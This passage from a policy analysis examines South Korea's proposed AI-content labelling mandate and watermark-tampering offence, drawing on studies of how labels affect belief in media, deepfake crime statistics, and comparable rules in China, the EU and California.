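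Companies can make forgery harder. Google ties each pattern to the picture that carries it, so copying the pattern onto another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that a company keep a compact record of every image it generates and accept a watermark only if the image matches a record. This would expose a forged mark on a news photograph that the company never produced. However, the company would have to store data about every customer's pictures, and the cost would probably force it to delete the records after a time.

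With C2PA records, a forger can't sign as Google without Google's secret key. But another signer can still attach a false description, as happened with the 500 images labelled human-edited. Viewers therefore have to judge whether to trust the signer, and most will not recognise the name.

A positive result from a detector can mislead even when nobody has forged anything. According to Rijo, a positive result from SynthID Detector means that AI probably generated or edited the file. A genuine news photograph brightened with an AI tool could therefore give the same result as an invented one. SynthID Detector shows which segments of a video or audio file carry the mark, but for images it reports only whether there is one. If Korean courts or platforms treated a positive result as proof that a file is fake, the retouched wedding photograph from the debate over editing exemptions would count as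 a fake.

### Models that users run themselves

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, known as weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. The developer then no longer controls whether the output carries a mark. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that added its watermark in a separate step, which a user could remove by disabling one line of code.

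Their own method makes this harder because the signature is part of the model. But someone who has the model can retrain it, so even a built-in mark depends partly on the user's cooperation. Gowal and colleagues expect removal to be particularly easy when the marking software is public.

The May bill does little about open-model output that never carried a mark. A person who runs an open model at home and posts the output would probably count as a user under the AI Basic Act, and users have no duty to label. The tampering ban would not clearly apply either, because the file never had a mark to damage or alter. The Assembly could require developers who offer open models in Korea to switch marking on by default, which would cover people who never change the settings. It would not stop people who deliberately choose a model that leaves no mark, and they are the most likely to be planning a deception.

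Open models also mean that Korean viewers can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a picture is real. Even if every company in Korea marked its output perfectly, the fire clip might come from a model on somebody's own computer, and a detector would find no mark.

### What a legal duty could achieve for each kind of mark

A duty to add metadata labels could give honest users and newsrooms a detailed history of a file at low cost. It would achieve little for people on social media unless the law also made platforms keep and display the metadata. Cho In-cheol's bill would require this, at least of large platforms, but Kim's would not. The law would also need to set a common format, or at least require platforms to read the main ones, because the Indicator audit shows the problem with letting each company pick its own. Even with these duties on platforms, a screenshot would not preserve the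 metadata.

Invisible watermarks could better serve the aims of Kim and the other sponsors because they can stay in a picture after screenshots, compression and modest cropping. But the bill, as reported, requires only a mark and sets no standard for durability. A company could comply by using one of the old methods that Abud and colleagues found close to useless after most alterations. The enforcement decree could require a minimum detection rate after specified common edits, with a limit on false alarms. It would need separate tests for images, video and sound, and regular revision as removal techniques improve.

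Such a standard would also make the tampering ban fairer. Prosecutors could not easily tell whether someone had removed a fragile mark on purpose or lost it in a careless upload. If an approved watermark survived ordinary cropping and compression, its absence would be better evidence of deliberate removal.

A law can make sure that the first viewers see a visible label, and it can regulate the label's size and position. It can't keep the label in later copies, except by making it intrusive or deterring people from cropping it out. Kim's bill seems to let companies choose between a visible and an invisible mark, so it would give up either the warning to viewers or the backup for when the label is removed.

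Requiring both a visible logo and a hidden watermark would work better for the street-fire clip. The logo would warn the first people who saw it, and after the woman cropped the clip, a platform could still find the hidden watermark and put a new label beside the video. This would require a watermark that survived the edit, a detector the platform could use and a duty for the platform to display what it found. Kim's bill doesn't clearly provide any of these.

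## Whether labels change what viewers believe and share

The Korean bills differ on who should apply an AI label and who should protect it, but all rest on the assumption that people who see a label are less likely to be deceived. Experiments partly support this. An AI label usually makes people somewhat less willing to believe that a pictured event happened. Its effect on whether they share the picture is less consistent, and it seems to have little or no effect on whether a written argument persuades them.

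### Belief in a labelled picture

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw a small banner below the image. In the first of two experiments, a banner stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person, and researchers usually consider a shift of 0.2 small.

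The effect was larger in Germany. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect*, 2026) showed 877 Instagram users there twelve posts, half of them with images that AI had made or altered, and asked them to rate whether each event had taken place. The label "AI-generated" lowered the ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union each judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. Some posts had "AI-Generated" in the corner of the image. When an AI image illustrated a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with the label and 82.1% without it. For every 100 people who saw such a post, the label therefore stopped about three from believing the claim, while about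 15 still believed it. The researchers had asked everyone to look for false claims, so even people who saw no labels were unusually suspicious. A label might have a larger effect on people who have no reason to doubt a picture, if they notice it.

### Sharing and persuasion

People sometimes share posts because they find them funny or care about the topic, so a label can change what people believe without changing what they share. In two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

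Other results are less clear. In a small experiment with 207 people, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that an AI label reduced willingness to share political news but not cultural news. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on platforms' labelling, cites two 2026 studies in which engagement with labelled content fell, and warns that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. That would be a problem for Cho In-cheol's bill, which relies on users to declare the AI content they post.

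AI labels appear to do very little to weaken persuasive writing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* that they moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, even though most participants believed the labels.

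This is probably because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph of a fire is evidence only if there was a fire. Labels should therefore matter most for realistic images and sound, which Article 31(3) covers. The Act's labels on text may still satisfy a reader's right to know, but they are unlikely to make AI-written arguments less persuasive.

### Video

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen them before. In one, a fictional official admits taking a bribe, and in another, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The researchers also showed this warning before genuine recordings of actors reading the same scripts.

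| Viewers who judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official (US) | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine recording of the official (US) | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer (UK) | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Genuine recording of the influencer (UK) | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning had a much larger effect than the labels on still images, but about half of the people who saw the warning still relied on the fake confession. When noise covered the official's confession, only 10.4% judged him guilty. Half of the viewers who accepted that the influencer's video was fake still used it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

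Each figure in the table comes from only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The characters were also fictional, so some viewers may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result in two British experiments with 1,250 people each. In the deepfake, a witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run. Before the video, a warning that the content was probably false appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings given by people who had seen no video.

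None of these experiments used sound alone, so they did not test the spoken notice that South Korea's transparency guidelines require for deepfake audio. A forged voice can deceive people in a phone call, where they have nothing to look at.

### Whether viewers notice the label

A warning that fills the screen before a video starts is much harder to miss than a logo in the corner. In December 2025, the polling company Hankook Research showed 1,000 adults an AI-generated video containing a Korean sentence stating that generative AI had made it (*AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사*, 2026). Only 39% of viewers said afterwards that they had seen the sentence. The share was 82% among people aged 18 to 29, but 14% among those in their sixties and 16% among those aged 70 or over.

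About 68% of the same people thought viewers would easily notice an AI label, and 77% expected the labelling duty to reduce the spread of fake images. They also needed help telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. On average they correctly identified only four of eight, no better than guessing. Young people were more confident than old people but hardly more accurate.

The age gap matters because some deceptive content is aimed at older people. Lee Tae-hyung (2026) reports in *2 in 10 health videos featuring 'expert' doctors are fake, study finds* that 42 of the top 100 YouTube videos on older people's health were AI-generated and 24 impersonated medical professionals. If viewers in their sixties miss labels as often as they did in the Hankook test, a logo would not warn most of the audience for these videos.

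Prominence also matters in other countries. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted they had at first overlooked the banner, even though they saw only one post. In *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), a University of Tokyo team compared a strong warning message with a discreet label on videos among 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. It concluded that the discreet labels now in common use do little to make viewers more alert.

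South Korea's guidelines already require a logo throughout the AI-generated part of a deepfake video, which gives viewers more chances to see it than a notice at the start would. But YouTube puts its label for most AI videos in the expanded description and shows a more prominent one only on videos about sensitive topics such as health and elections, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Cho's bill would therefore protect viewers better if it regulated where platforms place the label as well as whether they keep it.

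Other Korean experiments mostly concern advertising. *"Made with AI" 투명성의 역설* (김 and 문, 2026) tested how an AI label affects trust in a brand, and *생성형 AI 광고의 설득 효과* (최 and 박, 2026) tested a notice about human involvement in AI video advertisements. Neither study tested whether a label stops Koreans from believing in an event that never happened.

### "Made with AI" or "may mislead"

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may deceive. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". In the second experiment, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The "AI-Generated" label gave people a better idea of how the image had been made.

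Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such difference in Germany, where "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost identical effects. However, the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the comparison did not fully separate the two ideas. Viewers may also treat any label as a general warning without thinking much about the wording.

Article 31 could not easily require the stronger wording, even if it works better. An image generator can add "made with AI" to every file automatically, but someone would have to judge whether the finished post is misleading. If a government body made that judgment, the People Power Party could raise the same objection it makes to the July 2026 law on false information.

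### Doubting true content

Many people treat an AI label as evidence of whether a claim is true, though it only indicates how the media was made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images when the images were labeled. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels reduced both belief in true political news posts and willingness to share them.

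People distrust labelled content partly because they overestimate how much the AI did. *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* (The Decoder, 2024) describes an experiment in which readers became sceptical of news headlines when the label came without an explanation, but not when the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style. This supports Kim Woo-young's concern about light editing, since a plain AI logo could make people doubt the whole of a retouched photograph.

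False labels on genuine recordings do similar damage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with the bribed official, the false warning cut the share of participants who relied on the genuine confession from 89.7% to 65.8%. In another experiment, Marquart and a co-author found that a false accusation of disinformation made a genuine video less credible for three days but didn't change viewers' policy preferences. Forged AI marks could also make genuine recordings less credible.

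### Trusting whatever has no label

Once people are used to labels, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. In the German experiment, each person saw six AI images, and the labelled groups saw labels on only three of them. These groups rated the unlabelled images 1.9 points higher on the 0-to-100 scale than people who saw no labels, an increase about a fifth as large as the drop the label caused.

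Some of this extra trust is reasonable. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 videos in a Korean viewer's feed are AI-generated. Without labels, any one video has a 20% chance of being AI-generated. If every AI video starts with a label and 30% of them lose it, the viewer sees 140 labelled videos and 860 unlabelled ones. Only 60 of the unlabelled videos, or 7%, are AI-generated, so the viewer is right to trust them more than before, but would be wrong to trust them completely.

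The German results give a rough idea of the overall effect on belief. If a label lowers a video's rating by 9.1 points and a missing label raises it by 1.9, then the average change across all 200 AI videos, when a share s has lost its labels, is

−9.1 × (1 − s) + 1.9 × s

| AI videos that lose their labels | Chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated | Average change in ratings of AI videos |
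|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −9.1 points |
| 30% | 7% | −5.8 points |
| 60% | 13% | −2.5 points |
| 90% | 18% | +0.8 points |

On these figures, labels reduce overall belief in AI videos unless more than about 83% of the videos lose their labels. Platforms and editing remove many labels, but a mandate would not need perfect coverage to help.

The average doesn't show whether deceptive videos keep their labels, however. Suppose 20 of the 200 AI videos are meant to deceive, and their makers remove every label, while 40 of the other 180 videos lose theirs. The total loss is still 30% and the average change still −5.8 points. But viewers trust all 20 deceptive videos slightly more than they would if labels didn't exist, and most of the benefit comes from making people doubt videos that weren't meant to deceive.

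The calculation applies results for still images to video and assumes that the extra trust stays the same however many labels are missing. It may also exaggerate the danger, because when Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at unlabelled AI images separately, trust rose by only 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. The increase was clearer for authentic photographs, where more trust is usually good.

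Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who were shown AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. A labelling mandate might therefore make old footage of a real fire slightly more convincing when someone reposts it as breaking news. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of text headlines found no such effect.

### Victims of sexual deepfakes

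A sexual deepfake harms its victim even if nobody believes it is real. The people who made and requested it already know it is artificial, but the victim has still lost control over how others see her body. She may also face harassment at school or fear that the image will reappear.

A label might help the victim of a sexual deepfake persuade a parent or employer that the picture isn't real. But it wouldn't remove the picture or stop people from sharing it, and it might not fully protect her reputation. Clark and Lewandowsky didn't test sexual images, but many of their participants drew conclusions about a person from a video they knew was fake. For these victims, fast removal and action against the people responsible matter much more than a label.

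### From an experiment to a national mandate

Experiments can isolate the effect of a label because researchers decide at random who sees it. They are less useful for predicting what happens when a whole country introduces labels at once. Most participants see only a few posts, and many studies exclude people who fail an attention check. People scrolling in daily life pay less attention than these participants, so each label probably has a smaller effect on them. In experiments on sharing, researchers usually ask people what they would share instead of observing what they do share.

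The participants also differ from the Korean public. Pawelczyk and colleagues' participants were 31 on average, and 60% had completed higher education. But the Hankook test found that older Koreans rarely noticed the label. Most of the experiments on belief used still images, while the Reuters Institute's *South Korea* reports that Korean news audiences are moving quickly to short videos.

The effects of labels may grow or shrink over time, as people who see them every day may learn what they mean or stop noticing them. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, when many Americans knew little about generative AI, so labels may be less informative now than they were then.

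In experiments, researchers choose which images to label and know that the labels are correct. Under a mandate, companies may fail to comply, people may remove labels, and someone planning a fraud can switch to a model that never adds them. An experiment with a fixed set of posts cannot measure these reactions. It would also miss a possible benefit of the law, since some people might not post a fake if they knew it would be labeled.

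## Whether penalties reach the people who do harm, in Korea and abroad

Some people will remove labels even if labels work well on viewers. Kim Dai-sik's May bill would make this punishable by up to two years in prison, but that can reduce harm only if the police can catch them and the threat deters them. Both are doubtful for the people behind the worst deepfakes, who already risk longer sentences under other Korean laws.

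### The offences Korea already has

After the Telegram scandal of August 2024, the Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes from five years to seven. It also made watching or possessing them a crime, ABC News reported. The amendment removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute the image, so people can now be convicted for making a deepfake they never shared. Buying or viewing one is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*.

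South Korean election law bans making or sharing realistic AI content for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Fraud and defamation laws also apply to deepfakes, since neither depends on how the offender made the false material.

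| Conduct | Law | Penalty | What prosecutors must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or distributing a sexual deepfake | Sexual crimes act | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | Sexual content made from a real person's face, body or voice, against that person's will |
| Election deepfake in the last 90 days | Public Official Election Act | Up to 7 years, or 10 to 50 million won | Realistic AI content made or shared for campaigning |
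| Fraud | Criminal Act | Maximum of at least 10 years | A deception that obtained money or property |
| Online defamation with false facts | Network Act | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | A false statement about an identifiable person, with the aim of slandering them |
| Tampering with an AI mark | May bill | Up to 2 years or 20 million won | Damage, forgery or alteration of the mark; no harm to anyone |

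The new offence would change little for someone who makes a sexual deepfake and strips its watermark. That person already faces up to seven years in prison, and someone undeterred by that is unlikely to be deterred by the new maximum of nine. When a Korean court sentences a person for two separate crimes, it can raise the heavier maximum by half, but not above the two maximums added together, which here come to nine years. If the court treated making the deepfake and stripping the watermark as a single act, only the heavier penalty would apply and the maximum would stay at seven.

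The tampering offence would add more where there is no clear victim. The street-fire clip defames no one and takes no one's money. Korea used to have a crime of spreading false communications to harm the public interest, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2010 because the wording was too vague. If the clip sent fire engines to the district, prosecutors could charge the person responsible with obstructing officials by deception, which carries up to five years in prison. If it only frightened people, few criminal charges would fit, and the July 2026 law on false information works mainly through damages and regulatory fines. A tampering charge would partly fill that gap, but it would apply to the woman who cropped the clip, not the person who passed it off as news.

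Another gap is that the sexual deepfake offence doesn't cover images of fictional people. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) reports that a court in Goyang acquitted a man of distributing sexual deepfakes on Telegram because the evidence didn't establish that any of the women were real. A Democratic Party bill would extend the offence to fictional people who could pass for real ones, with the same seven-year maximum sentence. Kim's bill could also apply to such pictures if somebody removed their marks, but the charge would be for removing the marks rather than for the sexual content.

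Election law, unlike the AI Basic Act, places a labelling duty on the people who publish AI material. *Deepfakes, real votes*, a report on the local elections of June 2026, explains that outside the 90-day period, campaigners may use realistic AI material only if they clearly label it. The duty covers only elections, where deception is obviously harmful. Officials told the same outlet that much of the manipulated content circulates in closed online spaces, where they have trouble enforcing the rules.

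The election commission filed its first complaint in May 2025, well over a year after the Assembly enacted the ban on election deepfakes. The complaint covered material including ten YouTube videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. Open Net Korea (2025), an online free-expression group, filed a constitutional complaint against the ban in October 2025, and no ruling is confirmed. Criminalizing tampering with marks would be easier to defend than banning the content, since people could still publish labeled deepfakes.

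### What the police figures can and can't show

Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake sex crimes they recorded between November 2024 and October 2025, and arrested 1,438 people, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). For all online sexual crime, including illegal filming and child abuse material, solved cases rose 50.1%, from 2,273 to 3,411, and arrests rose 47.8%, from 2,406 to 3,557. Digital Today mistakenly presents these percentages as increases in detected deepfake cases and arrests. Financial News' report of the police announcement gives no growth rate for deepfakes alone.

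Even the correct percentages are weak evidence of whether penalties work. Reports of online sexual crime rose by 35%, from 3,270 to 4,413, and the share that police solved rose from 69.5% to 77.3%. If that share had stayed the same, police would have solved about 3,070 cases instead of about 3,410. Roughly 30% of the increase in solved cases therefore came from the higher share solved, and the rest came from more reports. Reports can rise because there is more crime, because more victims come forward, or because the law covers more conduct. The Korea Herald reported that police attributed the rise partly to easier AI tools and partly to the wider offence.

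Suppose people commit 10,000 offences in one year and the police detect 1,000. The next year, a new penalty deters a fifth of the offenders and a crackdown doubles the detection rate, so the police detect 1,600 of 8,000 offences. Detected offences have risen 60% even though actual offences have fallen 20%. The police would also detect 1,600 if the penalty had no effect, offences rose to 16,000 and the detection rate stayed at one in ten.

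Before South Korean police began their crackdown on 28 August 2024, they received 1.85 reports of deepfake sex crimes a day. Soon afterwards the average was 12.66, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Offending is unlikely to have risen sevenfold in a few weeks. Reports then fell from 17.57 a day in mid-September to 2.86 in late October, according to The Korea Times (2024). The heavier penalties took effect only in mid-October, so they can't explain most of that fall, although news of them may have helped. Reports may have fallen because victims who had waited to complain did so in the first weeks.

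The latest police figures are more encouraging. 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, reports 1,176 deepfake sex crimes from January to October 2026, down from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. Police credit tougher punishment and a government-wide response. Undercover investigations of online sexual crime more than tripled over the latest crackdown, so the fall is harder to attribute to a lack of police effort. But several things changed at once, and the police have no comparison group to separate the effect of tougher sentences from that of more investigations.

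Another official count has moved in the opposite direction. *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the body that reviews harmful online content received 17,378 sexual deepfake videos from January to August 2026, compared with 15,808 in all of 2025. That is about 2,170 a month, up 65% from about 1,320. Both trends may be real, because police count crimes and the review body counts videos. One offender can make hundreds of videos, and strangers can keep uploading copies after the arrest, so arrests may succeed while victims still find more of the material online.

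None of these figures concerns a tampering law, since Korea has never had one outside copyright. But they are a reason to be cautious about judging Kim's bill by prosecution counts. If the bill passed and tampering prosecutions rose from zero to 500 a year, supporters could call that success and critics could call it proof of a growing problem, but neither would know how many people the law had deterred from tampering.

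### Who the offenders are

Teenagers made up about 62% of deepfake suspects in the 2024–25 crackdown and 59% of suspects in false-video cases in the next one. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* reports that they made up 80.8% of the 573 suspects in the first eleven months of 2024, and that 94 suspects were aged 10 to 13. Korean law does not hold children under 14 criminally liable. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports that in July 2026 police caught eight middle-school boys who had made sexual deepfakes of girls at their school. Police sent the four older boys to prosecutors and the four younger ones to juvenile court.

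A penalty deters only people who know about it. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects treated deepfakes as entertainment for friends and didn't realise they were committing a serious offence. The Telegram scandal had filled the news two years earlier. If some teenagers don't realise that making a naked picture of a classmate is a crime, very few will know that it is also a crime to crop out a watermark.

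Adults who know the law sometimes ignore it. In October 2026 Edaily reported the arrest of a serving police officer whom investigators accuse of making sexual deepfakes of acquaintances and spreading them on Telegram. Prosecutors had let the officer off without a trial in a similar earlier case. This is one unproven case, but it fits a common finding in criminology that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

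Many offenders are also easy for the victim to identify. 서울신문's *다시 만나자” 딥페이크 유포·협박… 가해자 43% ‘전 연인’* (2026) reports that 42.5% of women victims named a former partner, and describes a man who used deepfake pictures to threaten his ex-girlfriend through her friends and employer. Criminal law can deal with him. The threat is the same whether or not he removed a watermark, and the police don't need one to identify him.

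### Proving who removed a mark

Tampering with a mark has no such complainant. People deceived by an unmarked clip don't know it once had a mark, and the company that applied the mark usually doesn't see the copy. To convict, prosecutors would have to prove that the file once carried a mark, that the defendant's edit destroyed it, and that the defendant knew it would.

A missing watermark is very weak evidence that someone removed it deliberately. Suppose 1,000 marked clips circulate and people deliberately strip the mark from ten of them. If ordinary handling by apps destroys the mark in 30% of the others, 307 clips lose it, and only about 3% of those were stripped on purpose. If ordinary handling destroys the mark only 1% of the time, the share rises to about half. That might justify an investigation, but no court could convict on it.

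Better evidence is mostly on the suspect's phone or computer. Police might find the watermarked original alongside the copy with the watermark removed, or a record that the suspect searched for removal software minutes before the upload. The company that runs the generator may also have records linking the image to an account. But police need a suspect before they can get any of this, and they will usually have one because of some other crime. The tampering charge would then mostly be added to existing prosecutions for fraud or sexual deepfakes, where it matters least.

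Tampering on its own would be discovered mainly when people are careless or open about it. A student who posts a cropped picture under her real name and mentions the crop in a comment is much easier to prosecute than a fraudster using a borrowed account. Unless prosecutors chose their cases carefully, they could end up mostly charging people who had no reason to hide.

Tracing an anonymous account usually requires records from a foreign company. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466, or 58%, according to figures presented at the August forum. If a case needed records from two foreign services, and each independently answered 58% of requests, police would get both about a third of the time. These requests concerned crimes that nearly every country takes seriously. A company in California may be less willing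 to identify a customer for cropping out a watermark.

Criminal sentences matter even less for offenders who live abroad. Korean criminal law covers what a foreigner does abroad only if it is one of certain listed crimes, or a crime against Korea or its people that is also a crime where it was committed. Most countries don't punish individuals for removing an AI mark, so prosecutors would need to show that part of the offence took place in Korea. Korea also hasn't joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it in 2023. Cho wants Korea to join and to place liaison officers in the countries where the big platforms are based. Both steps would help against every kind of deepfake crime, and Korea could take them without creating a new offence.

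Removing the content is no easier. An official of the review body told the same forum that overseas sites rarely comply with its requests. When they don't, the body asks Korean internet providers to block the page, but the original stays online for anyone who gets around the block.

### What copyright law does about removed information

Copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Photographs and recordings often carry "rights management information", such as the author's name and the terms of use, in the file's metadata. A 1996 treaty requires its members to act against people who remove this information, and Korea does so in Article 104-3 of its Copyright Act.

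That article forbids intentionally removing or altering the information, or adding false information, when the person knows or should know that this will cause or hide copyright infringement. It also forbids distributing a work knowing that someone has removed its information. Removal is a crime only if the person does it as a business or for profit, and knows that it will cause or hide infringement. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. In other cases the copyright owner can sue.

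Kim's bill has a lower maximum penalty but, as the published summary describes it, applies much more widely, because it doesn't require a link to a further wrong or a profit. A teacher who crops an AI logo off an image for a class handout could commit a crime under the bill, though cropping the author's name off a photograph for the same purpose is not a crime under Article 104-3. Unlike the list of prohibited acts in Kim's bill, the copyright rule explicitly names removal. It also covers people who knowingly pass on the stripped copy. If the bill adopted that last provision, it would cover someone who reposts the fire clip knowing that its mark is gone, but not someone who finds the clip in a group chat and knows nothing of its history.

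In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, photographers sued a company whose software unintentionally removed the metadata from their pictures of houses when it processed the files. A US federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2018 because the photographers hadn't shown that it knew, or had reason to know, that losing the metadata would help somebody infringe their copyright. A general possibility that it might help was not enough. A Korean platform that converts millions of videos would want the same protection, but the summary of Kim's bill doesn't mention any.

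The comparison fails on enforcement. Photographers lose money when somebody strips their names from pictures, so they search for copies and bring cases at their own expense. An AI mark protects the public as a whole, so no individual has a particular reason to search for violations. The state would have to do nearly all the enforcement, so a narrow offence makes more sense because police could concentrate on the few cases that matter.

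### Prison for a person and a fine for a company

South Korea's constitution allows the state to limit a freedom only as far as necessary. The Constitutional Court asks whether a law has a legitimate aim and a suitable means, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the law's benefit outweighs its burden. Protecting viewers from deception is a legitimate aim, and punishing people who remove marks has some connection to it. The bill is more vulnerable on the question of milder measures, because lawmakers have already proposed two. Lee Sang-hwi of the People Power Party would punish the same acts with an administrative fine of up to 30 million won. Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party would set the limit at 10 million won in the Network Act, Digital Today reports.

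The penalty for companies makes the prison term harder to justify. Shin & Kim describe a corrective order that warns companies, but a person who crops one picture gets no such warning. Yet a company's failure may put thousands of unmarked deepfakes into circulation, compared with the single copy that the person altered.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, as a general rule, intent, while a company can break its duty through an oversight. They can also point to a risk beyond the fine. Cooley (2026), an American law firm, notes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, which would cost a large generator far more than 30 million won. But a missing label would rarely pose such a threat, so the fine is probably the most a company would face for an ordinary breach.

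Few people would go to prison for cropping. Korean prosecutors can drop a minor case even when the evidence is good, and courts often suspend short sentences. The investigation itself would be the greater burden, with a seized phone, months of uncertainty and possibly a criminal record for a 15-year-old. Prosecutors' restraint is also a poor substitute for clear wording, because people can't tell from the bill which edits are safe. Cautious people may avoid harmless edits while reckless people carry on.

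An offence limited to people who intend to deceive or to hide another crime would be easier to defend. Everyone else could face an administrative fine or no penalty. Prosecutors would mostly pursue people whose conduct shows their intent, such as someone who crops the fire clip and posts it with the name of a real district.

### Rules in China, the EU and California

China, the EU and California divide responsibilities differently. Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026), a survey by a research group based partly at Stanford University, lists the main laws as they stood in May 2026. China's labelling measures were in force by then. The main duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and in California's AI Transparency Act were due to start on 2 August 2026.

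| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Companies that generate or supply the content; people who post it must declare it | AI providers add machine-readable marks; businesses and public bodies that use AI disclose deepfakes | Providers of generators with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Platforms | Must check files for marks and label posts | No duty in Article 50; separate EU law names deepfake labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks | From January 2027, large platforms must show records of origin and may not knowingly strip them |
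| Removing a mark | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide one, or supply tools for doing so | Article 50 has no ban for private individuals | No general ban for individuals; providers must make hidden marks very hard to remove where feasible |
| Penalties | Those in other Chinese laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 5,000 dollars per violation, with each day counted separately |
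| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, with a later date proposed for older systems | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January 2026 |
| Enforcement | The regulator has announced deletions and action against accounts | No fine confirmed | No penalty confirmed |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but the final deadline for these systems is unconfirmed. A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how to comply with Article 50. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine metadata with an invisible watermark and prohibit removal of the marks in their terms of use. A customer who removed a mark would break a contract and might lose an account, but would not commit a crime.

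China's rule comes closest to Kim's bill in binding individuals, but it requires malice, which should spare the teacher with the diagram. It also covers anyone who supplies tools or services for removing marks. Kim's bill, as reported, doesn't mention such suppliers, although they may be the better target. A website that sells watermark removal has to advertise, so police can find it without searching anyone's phone, and closing it would affect all its customers. The Assembly would need to limit such a ban to tools made mainly for removing marks, since the ordinary cropping tool on a phone can also remove some of them. Free software hosted abroad would still be available.

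China also gives platforms a procedure for files that have lost their marks. A platform that finds a metadata label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the person posting declares the use of AI, the notice says the content is possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. The cropped fire clip could get the "suspected" label without anyone proving who cropped it. Viewers would then see a warning, which a prosecution months later would not give them, but platforms could also mislabel genuine footage as suspected.

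A Chinese service may leave out the visible label if a customer asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling. The service must then keep records of the request for at least six months. These records would help prove who received an unlabelled file, but the rule also makes companies store information about people who have done nothing wrong.

Chinese officials can trace a penalised account to a person because China requires users to register with their real identities. Korea had a similar rule for large websites until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012 for restricting anonymous speech. Like the Korean police figures, China's announcements of deleted posts and penalised accounts cover only what officials found, so they don't show how much was missed.

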